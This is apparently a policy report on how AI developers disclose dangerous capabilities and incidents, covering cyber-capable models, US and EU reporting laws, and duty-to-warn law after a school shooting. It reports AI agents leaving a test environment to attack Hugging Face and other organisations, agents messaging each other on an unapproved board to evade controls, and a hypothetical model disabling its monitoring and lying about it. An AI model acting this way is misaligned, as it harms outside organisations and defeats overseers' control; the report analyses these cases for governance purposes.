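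In one example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into the computers that run critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA checks the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security to protect the model from theft. The government and the developer then use the model to find and repair weak points in the country's infrastructure. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

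This plan works only while attackers do not know about the ability or cannot get a model that has it. A theft or a careless rival with an equally good model could end the head start. Fixing one program does not remove the ability, so the delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it. They can do a lot about hacking, because the model that finds the flaws can help fix them. Vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take much longer, so a few weeks' notice of a biological danger might change little.

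Governments have adopted only parts of this system. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The central coordinator does not seem to exist. California's Office of Emergency Services and the European AI Office both receive confidential reports from developers, but neither seems required to pass warnings on to the hospitals or software maintainers who could use them.

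OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. The company wants governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release. For now, AI companies mostly decide who the defenders are.

### How much detail to publish

A company can announce that its model has crossed a capability threshold without giving details, or it can include the tests and scores, or even the prompts and the working attack. Each added detail makes it easier for outsiders to check the claim and for attackers to copy the method.

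OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives partial details of two attacks by the company's model Astra. In one, Astra built an attack that took effect when a browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the other, it turned an ordinary user's account on an operating system into one with full control. OpenAI described both targets as hardened but did not name them. Without the names, an attacker learns that such attacks are possible but not where to look, and a sceptical reader can't confirm them.

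Disclosing no more than this seems reasonable until the maker fixes the flaws. After that, most of the reason for secrecy is gone, and a deadline like Project Zero's makes it likely that the details will be published. Warnings about what a model can do have no customary deadline. It may never be safe to publish a pathogen procedure, but the company could still publish how it ran the test and how often the safeguard failed.

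### What companies must publish or report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's release date, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all of this.

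A company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It may publish the report at the moment of release, so the law does not give the public any time to object.

The transparency report is due only when a company makes a model available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries but can read the developer's framework, which must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar rule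 on confidential quarterly summaries.

In Europe, companies that have signed the Code of Practice send the regulator, the AI Office, a full report on each new model by the time they put it on the market. The report covers the risks, the safeguards, and how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. The company has to publish a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

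Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. That may be enough time to find a bad safeguard, but neither the Californian nor the European rules make a company wait for the regulator's approval.

### Models that stay inside the company

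If a company never releases a model, the public may get no report on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of information that developers should disclose. The proposal covers models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or running its core systems, even if customers can also use them.

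| Category | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, differences from released models, share of computing power | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress and spot sudden jumps | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own work |
| Usage | Tasks, time the model works without human direction, share of its work that people check | Outsiders can judge how far an accident might spread | Reveals working methods; weak oversight looks bad |
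| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of tests for misbehaviour | Outsiders can judge the protection and may find its weak points | Attackers, or a misbehaving model, could learn how to evade it |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, how staff report problems | Shows whether the company has planned for misuse and accidents | Embarrassment; managers may avoid looking for problems they would have to report |

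Charnock and colleagues would handle most of the risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or independent evaluators. A company could, for instance, reveal that it monitors its models without explaining how to avoid the monitor. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. Regular reports would be better than system cards, which appear only when a company releases something.

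If a company will not disclose everything, it could start with the worrying behaviours it watches for and its planned responses, the main differences from released models, the safeguards, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. That share is particularly useful because readers could track it over time. If it fell from 80% in spring to 30% in autumn, the company would have to explain the drop.

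Readers would still have to trust the number. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written claim can be used against them later. That may be optimistic, because the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen, and that is not much for a company with billions in revenue. Even an honest company can be wrong about its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

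### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview resembles the 2024 proposal, except that the company also acted as coordinator. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model for misbehaviour before wide internal use. Anthropic first used the model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later. In between, the public heard about it only through a leak.

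On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the danger it posed and a plan for dealing with that danger, all in the same announcement. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Breakthrough* reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days, including critical flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) adds that it had found vulnerabilities in every browser and operating system. Anthropic argued that attackers would exploit the model if the company released it broadly.

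Instead, Anthropic offered the model to more than 40 organisations through Project Glasswing. They would use it to find and repair flaws in their own software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start and lists Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among the participants. The announcement named these companies, so they must have known about the model before the public did.

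Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), posted on 2 June, repeated an earlier count of more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity that the company's partners had found. After several weeks of work with those partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. An update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that on 6 October the company opened a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security teams could apply. By then the programme also included newer models.

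The case for starting with large technology companies is that billions of people depend on their software. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it can't use the model to check the old program that runs its scanners.

Outsiders can eventually check part of Anthropic's announcement, which is an advantage over most warnings about AI. When a maintainer confirms a flaw and releases a fix, that provides evidence independent of Anthropic. It is harder to check whether the company warned people soon enough, because outsiders would need to know when its testers first understood what the model could do.

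### GPT-6 Astra

The public first heard of Astra on Sunday 2 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that the unreleased model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems at a cost of about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026).

On Friday 7 August, OpenAI warned that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of testing. It was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and monitoring it for risky actions, including during training. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. The post contained no test scores, but people learned of the danger within a day of the company's conclusion, and almost four weeks before anyone could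 use the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI argued in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra and the attack on Hugging Face together made better monitoring and containment more urgent. Other OpenAI models had carried out the attack. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

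On 1 September OpenAI said in a post that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and this time it gave evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models write attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In that test, Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about. OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers when it published the post.

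In the same post, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In a set of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve, which is a higher failure rate than the invented tester's two in forty, but the requests were different and OpenAI has further filters behind the refusals. Another test checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

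OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September and initially gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It had promised fuller test results in the system card at launch, so anyone who wanted to dispute the claim that a Critical model was safe to release had two days to do it without the system card.

OpenAI's August warning gave people time to prepare but included little evidence. More evidence came in its September post, when almost no time was left. The company could have done better without helping attackers, for instance by publishing the refusal rates and the system card two weeks before the rollout. It might reply that rivals were close behind and that defenders needed the model quickly. Those are reasons to hurry the release to defenders, but they do not explain why the system card had to wait.

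### After Astra

The public learned about the next version from the press. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

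OpenAI may well have been right to hold the model back. But because it did not release the model, SB 53 did not require a transparency report, and the laws on release gave the public no right to hear about a result that had worried the company enough to cancel a launch. Other developers could have used the finding to check their own models. A rule that made companies announce every cancelled release might discourage them from cancelling, though a brief notice after a fixed delay would probably not burden them much.

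OpenAI returned to staged disclosure with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. On 5 November it rated the model Critical and released it to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. The model had also helped write working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes.

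These totals are fairly safe to publish, since an attacker who knows that Linux has hundreds of unknown flaws still has to find one. They also show that staged disclosure has a practical limit, because a model can find flaws faster than people can check and install fixes, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

Companies continued to show off unreleased models when the news was good. As Mills reported on 24 November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Such a proof can show that a company has a much stronger model than the ones it sells, but it does not show whether the model obeys instructions.

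OpenAI also wants companies to agree on when a warning or a halt is due. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits. A company whose model was about to pass a limit would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI published its own models' perplexity figures to help establish a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies.

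## How a company reports an incident, and how fast

Several governments now set deadlines for reporting incidents in which harm has already begun, such as a model breaking into another organisation's computers or a thief copying a model's weights. The deadline for the most urgent incidents is 24 hours.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it was in force during all of that year's incidents. The EU's AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

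### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, have extra duties, but smaller ones must report incidents too.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

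1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

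A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
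- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition is narrow. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is injured, the company does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. SB 53's employee protections use a broader definition, which includes thefts that damage property. If a chatbot helps a man plan a shooting that kills three people, the company probably doesn't have to report that either, because three deaths are far fewer than 50 and the company never lost control of the model. The invented tester's two failures in forty would not count, because nobody outside the company had misused the model.

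Only the fourth category can apply when a model has harmed nobody, so it is the most likely to matter inside an AI company. It is also the hardest to apply. The company has to decide whether its model deceived it and whether the deception shows that a catastrophe has become more likely, and an optimistic manager could answer no to both.

The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. SB 53 does not require an explanation of the cause. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state has to review only the reports from developers.

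### When the clock starts

A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a customer's threat to hurt somebody would not normally trigger it.

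SB 53 does not define discovery. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) is more precise. It gives the developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* also sets a 72-hour deadline, which runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Both states have the same 24-hour rule as California.

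The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also define a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does, so the new laws will speed up reporting without making many more events reportable.

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. Suppose an engineer sees in the logs on 1 March 2027 that a model switched off its own monitoring and then gave a false account of what it had done. A colleague confirms this on 4 March. On 18 March the company's safety committee decides that the event is a critical safety incident.

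In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours probably run from the Monday or the Thursday, so the report is due on 4 or 7 March, well before the committee meets. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee decided what it was, which would give it until 2 April. The state could reply that the company discovered the incident on the Monday, so the report was due on 16 March.

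### The European rules

According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to notify the European AI Office and national authorities about serious incidents. The Code of Practice sets out how. In its comparison of the European and American rules, METR writes that the European ones generally cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

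Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

A company gets longer to report a death than a break-in, possibly because the effects of a break-in can spread within hours, while it may take time to work out whether a model contributed to someone's death.

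The Code covers several events that the American laws leave out. A theft of model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if it injures nobody, and a single death can be enough to require a report. The Code also requires much more information. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures. The Commission published a form for them on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

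The European rules also have a gap, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover an incident with an unreleased model, even though its unreleased models are its newest and least understood.

### The deadlines compared

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Clock starts | Maximum fine | What the public gets |
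|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Discovery | $1 million per violation | Anonymised totals in an annual report, first due 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Determination or reasonable belief; discovery of the danger for the 24 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Anonymised totals in an annual report, from 1 January 2028 |
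| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Reasonable belief; discovery of the danger for the 24 hours | $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Anonymised totals in an annual report, due by 1 January 2029 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (since 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026) | European AI Office and national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness that the model was involved | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No public version required |

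For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. The American fines are small by comparison. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes that New York's original maximums, $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for each later one, were ten times the current ones.

In all three states, the fines apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million has the same duty to report an incident, but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give injured people no right to sue.

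A company can also bind itself to do more than these deadlines require. In California, a large developer's published framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework promised to tell a victim within two days, the company could face a penalty for waiting three weeks.

Federal law may change these rules. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. All three states already have provisions that would let a company follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Democrats, who won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, have also signalled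 that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

### Who gets to read the reports

The public will not see most of these reports. All three states exempt them from their public-records laws, so a journalist who asks California for OpenAI's incident reports has no right to receive them. Legislators wrote in SB 53 that disclosure could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a report secret until the flaw is fixed, but a weaker one afterward, and the exemption has no end date.

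The annual reports will combine and anonymise the incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due to the Legislature on 1 January 2027. Since only a few companies train models this large, it will be difficult to give specifics without revealing which company was involved. A useful report might describe how a type of control failed and how the developer repaired it, since a count of incidents alone would not help anyone make a model safer.

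The states can share individual reports with other parts of government. California may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office can also write rules requiring developers to publish or report more, including information after an incident. If it required developers to publish that information, other companies could learn from an accident without waiting for the annual totals.

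None of the three state laws specifically requires a developer to tell the victim. If a model breaks into a company's servers and the developer finds out first, the developer could meet its deadline by reporting to the state while the victim knows nothing. Data-breach laws do not fully solve this, because they usually require the organisation that held the data to report the breach, and it can't report a breach it has not noticed.

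A company that reports an incident confidentially can still break the law by what it says in public. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would be taking a legal risk if it flatly denied a serious incident, and would usually be safer saying nothing.

### Three cases from 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a hacking evaluation. Hugging Face announced the attack publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI published its full technical account on 26 August.

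OpenAI took much longer to report an incident that occurred on 18 June at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It discovered the incident in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that on 30 July the company disclosed breaches that had happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

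| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notice outside the developer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July: Hugging Face tells the public | 3 days from the end of the attack to the announcement; 7 days to OpenAI's discovery |
| Incident at the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September: OpenAI tells the government | 84 days from the event; between 10 and 40 days from discovery |
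| Anthropic models breach three organisations | During tests dating back to April | By 30 July | 30 July: Anthropic tells the public | Between 91 and 120 days from the earliest tests |

In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. If it found out on 1 August, 44 of the 84 days had already passed, and if it found out on 31 August, 74 had. A shorter reporting deadline would not have reduced that part of the delay, because every deadline in these laws starts when the company learns something.

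The Hugging Face attack came to light sooner because the victim noticed it. Developers should not count on victims noticing, since many organisations have weaker security than a technology company and may never detect an attack. Developers would find incidents more reliably by checking their own agents' records soon after each test. The laws encourage such checks only indirectly, through the frameworks in which companies describe how they identify incidents.

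### Did any rule require a report?

The Hugging Face attack resembles the events SB 53 was written to address. The agents left their test environment and carried out a cyberattack. But there are no reports of deaths or injuries, or of anything close to $1 billion in damage, so three of the four categories do not seem to apply.

The fourth category might apply if the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls. METR later found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. Those messages may show that the agents evaded a control, but it is less clear that they deceived anyone. OpenAI could also argue that the attack began in an evaluation, but that defence is probably weak because SB 53 exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and this one tested hacking.

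If the attack counted, OpenAI's California deadline was 4 August, 15 days after it traced the attack on 20 July. The 72-hour deadline under the New York and Illinois rules would have been 23 July. It might have been earlier if OpenAI's staff had read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July and recognised the activity from their own logs. The public cannot check California's records to see whether OpenAI filed a report there.

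Under European rules, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report would have been due on 25 July if the models fell within the Act's definition. That depends on whether OpenAI had put them on the market. The duty to report already existed in July, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August.

The Medicare incident is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the portal stopped working, whether anyone's records were exposed and whether a model misled OpenAI, but its dates can still be checked against the deadlines. Notice on 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. Even if OpenAI had discovered it as late as 31 August, the notice would have missed both a 72-hour deadline, which would have ended on 3 September, and Europe's five-day limit, which would have ended on 5 September.

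These calculations favour OpenAI, because none of the four sets of rules would have required it to notify Australia. It could have reported to California and the EU on time without telling the Australian government, whose portal was involved. A duty to tell the affected organisation, wherever it is, would have been more useful here than a faster report to California.

Anthropic's breaches perhaps fit SB 53's fourth category least well, because its models may have deceived nobody if they simply followed the instructions in a badly configured test. A public announcement on 30 July would fall within 15 days of discovery only if Anthropic discovered the first breach on or after 15 July, and within 72 hours only if it did so on or after 27 July. An announcement is also different from a report to a regulator, which Anthropic could have made earlier and in confidence.

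AI models broke into at least four real organisations in these cases, and California may not have required a report about any of them. Such break-ins are serious enough that a regulator should want to know about them even if the damage was minor, because the same failure could do far more harm next time. One argument against changing the law is that a state office with a small technical staff could be overwhelmed if companies sent it every test that went wrong, and might then miss the report that mattered. But break-ins at real organisations are rare, so requiring reports of them alone would probably not overwhelm the office.

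### How aviation gets people to report

Aviation has had a system for learning from near misses for about fifty years. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's crew.

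The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who makes a mistake or sees a hazard can send NASA a report. Analysts remove names and other identifying details, alert the FAA to urgent dangers, and add reports to a database anyone can search. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided the violation was not deliberate and the pilot has a clean recent record.

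People use the confidential system because reporting protects them, the recipient cannot punish them, and they can see that other people's reports lead to warnings and repairs. A separate rule requires operators to notify federal investigators of accidents immediately, so the confidential system supplements compulsory reporting.

The AI laws keep reports confidential but lack most of these other features. In Illinois, the developer reports to the Attorney General, the only official who can seek a fine. California's reports go to an emergency office, whose role is closer to NASA's, but that office may share them with other agencies. None of the three state laws provides for a lighter penalty if a company reports promptly. In Europe, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's view that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm is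 unsure whether this will hold in practice.

A version for AI could let employees and companies report near misses to a technical body with no power to fine them. The body would remove identifying details and send the lessons to every developer. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where a report could have come from any of thousands of crews. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of the model or the test might identify the company.

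Leniency is also harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. A pilot who misreads a chart has usually made an honest mistake and was also at risk in the aircraft. A company may have skipped a safeguard to save money, and prompt reporting should not excuse that. The aviation rule partly addresses this problem by excluding deliberate violations. An AI rule could do the same, but a regulator would then need the company's internal messages to find out what its managers knew.

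## When a company should tell police about a dangerous user

The incident laws mostly deal with models that go wrong. If a user tells a chatbot that he plans to shoot people, the model may be working normally, and the danger comes from the user. California's 24-hour rule would not usually apply, so the company must decide whether to call the police. American courts have faced a similar question about therapists since the 1970s.

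### The Tarasoff decision

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors he intended to kill a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided he needed to be confined, and they alerted the campus police. The police thought he seemed rational, made him promise to stay away from her, and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

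Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist has a "special relationship" with a patient, which can create a duty to protect other people from that patient. A therapist has a duty under this ruling if:

1. the therapist determines, or should have determined, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence, and
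2. the therapist could reasonably identify the likely victim.

The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect that person, which can include a warning. The claim against the police failed because the court found that they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tarasoff.

California put the duty into a statute in 1985, and therapists there can now satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that have not recognised a duty in any form.

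Courts also disagree about threats against nobody in particular. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials had released a young offender who had said he would kill an unspecified child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because there was no identifiable victim. In the same year, a federal court in Nebraska allowed a claim over a psychiatric patient who had fired into a crowded nightclub, holding that foreseeable danger to a group of people was enough. A user who talks to a chatbot about a mass shooting will usually be closer to these two cases than to Poddar's.

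### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it for violent content. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that some employees urged the company to alert the authorities. OpenAI decided not to, because it did not think the conversations met its threshold of an imminent and credible risk.

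Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI gave the second account to the police. Eleven days after the shooting, the *Journal* revealed the earlier ban and that staff had wanted to report it. Canadian ministers then met the company. The Logic reported that OpenAI told them its new protocols would have sent the messages to the police, and that it promised to set up points of contact with Canadian police forces. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter expressing regret that nobody had alerted the authorities.

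A threshold low enough to catch this account would also catch similar accounts, most of which probably belong to people who will never attack anyone. OpenAI's claim about its new protocols would be more useful if the company also published how many more people it now reports.

### What the courts have and have not decided

Victims' families, survivors and the school district have sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California, and British Columbia joined them on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The plaintiffs also allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

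OpenAI accepts that it banned the account and did not call the police, but denies that it had a duty to call them. On 18 November it asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It also wants the case heard in British Columbia. The province wants it to stay in California because the chat logs and the company's internal review records are in the United States, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on this for 17 December.

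On 3 December Corley ruled that the public should see most of the chat material. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she set 8 December as the date for filing versions of the complaints with only weapon-making instructions and one name redacted. OpenAI had argued that disclosure could harm a Canadian police investigation, but no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. OpenAI also cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts what communications providers may reveal. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that Corley held OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it lets a provider tell the authorities about a life-threatening emergency.

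Her order decided only what the public may read. No court has yet found that OpenAI was negligent or that calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

### Whether Tarasoff applies to a chatbot company

One plaintiff, a victim's husband, has argued that OpenAI had a therapist's duty to protect. The company replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, an argument also reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). It added that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot.

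OpenAI is probably right that it falls outside California's statute, which covers psychotherapists. But the *Tarasoff* court created the duty before there was a statute, and a court could extend it to a new relationship. A therapist examines the patient, is trained to judge danger, and can start the process of having someone confined. A chatbot company can do none of this, though it can read everything the user has typed and close the account. The user can then open another account, and the company may lose track of them.

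Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, supports a limited duty. She argues that *Tarasoff* may be easier to apply to software companies than it was to therapists, because therapists had to break a strong promise of confidentiality and chatbot companies have made a much weaker one. Her approach also avoids the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, which affects claims about a manufacturer's failure to warn. She would begin with conversations that automated systems have already flagged as dangerous.

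Lior calls Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because the software flagged the account and people then reviewed it. In the Florida State University case, by contrast, Curley reported that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. A court could therefore find a duty in the first case but not the second.

She also sees problems with a duty to warn. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and a content moderator may have no clinical training. It may be unclear whom the company should protect. OpenAI says that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the Tumbler Ridge account mentioned the school. Global News cites a Mother Jones report that messages on the banned account discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall. Neither description identifies a particular person as a target, so the plaintiffs would have a stronger case under the Nebraska approach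 than under *Thompson*.

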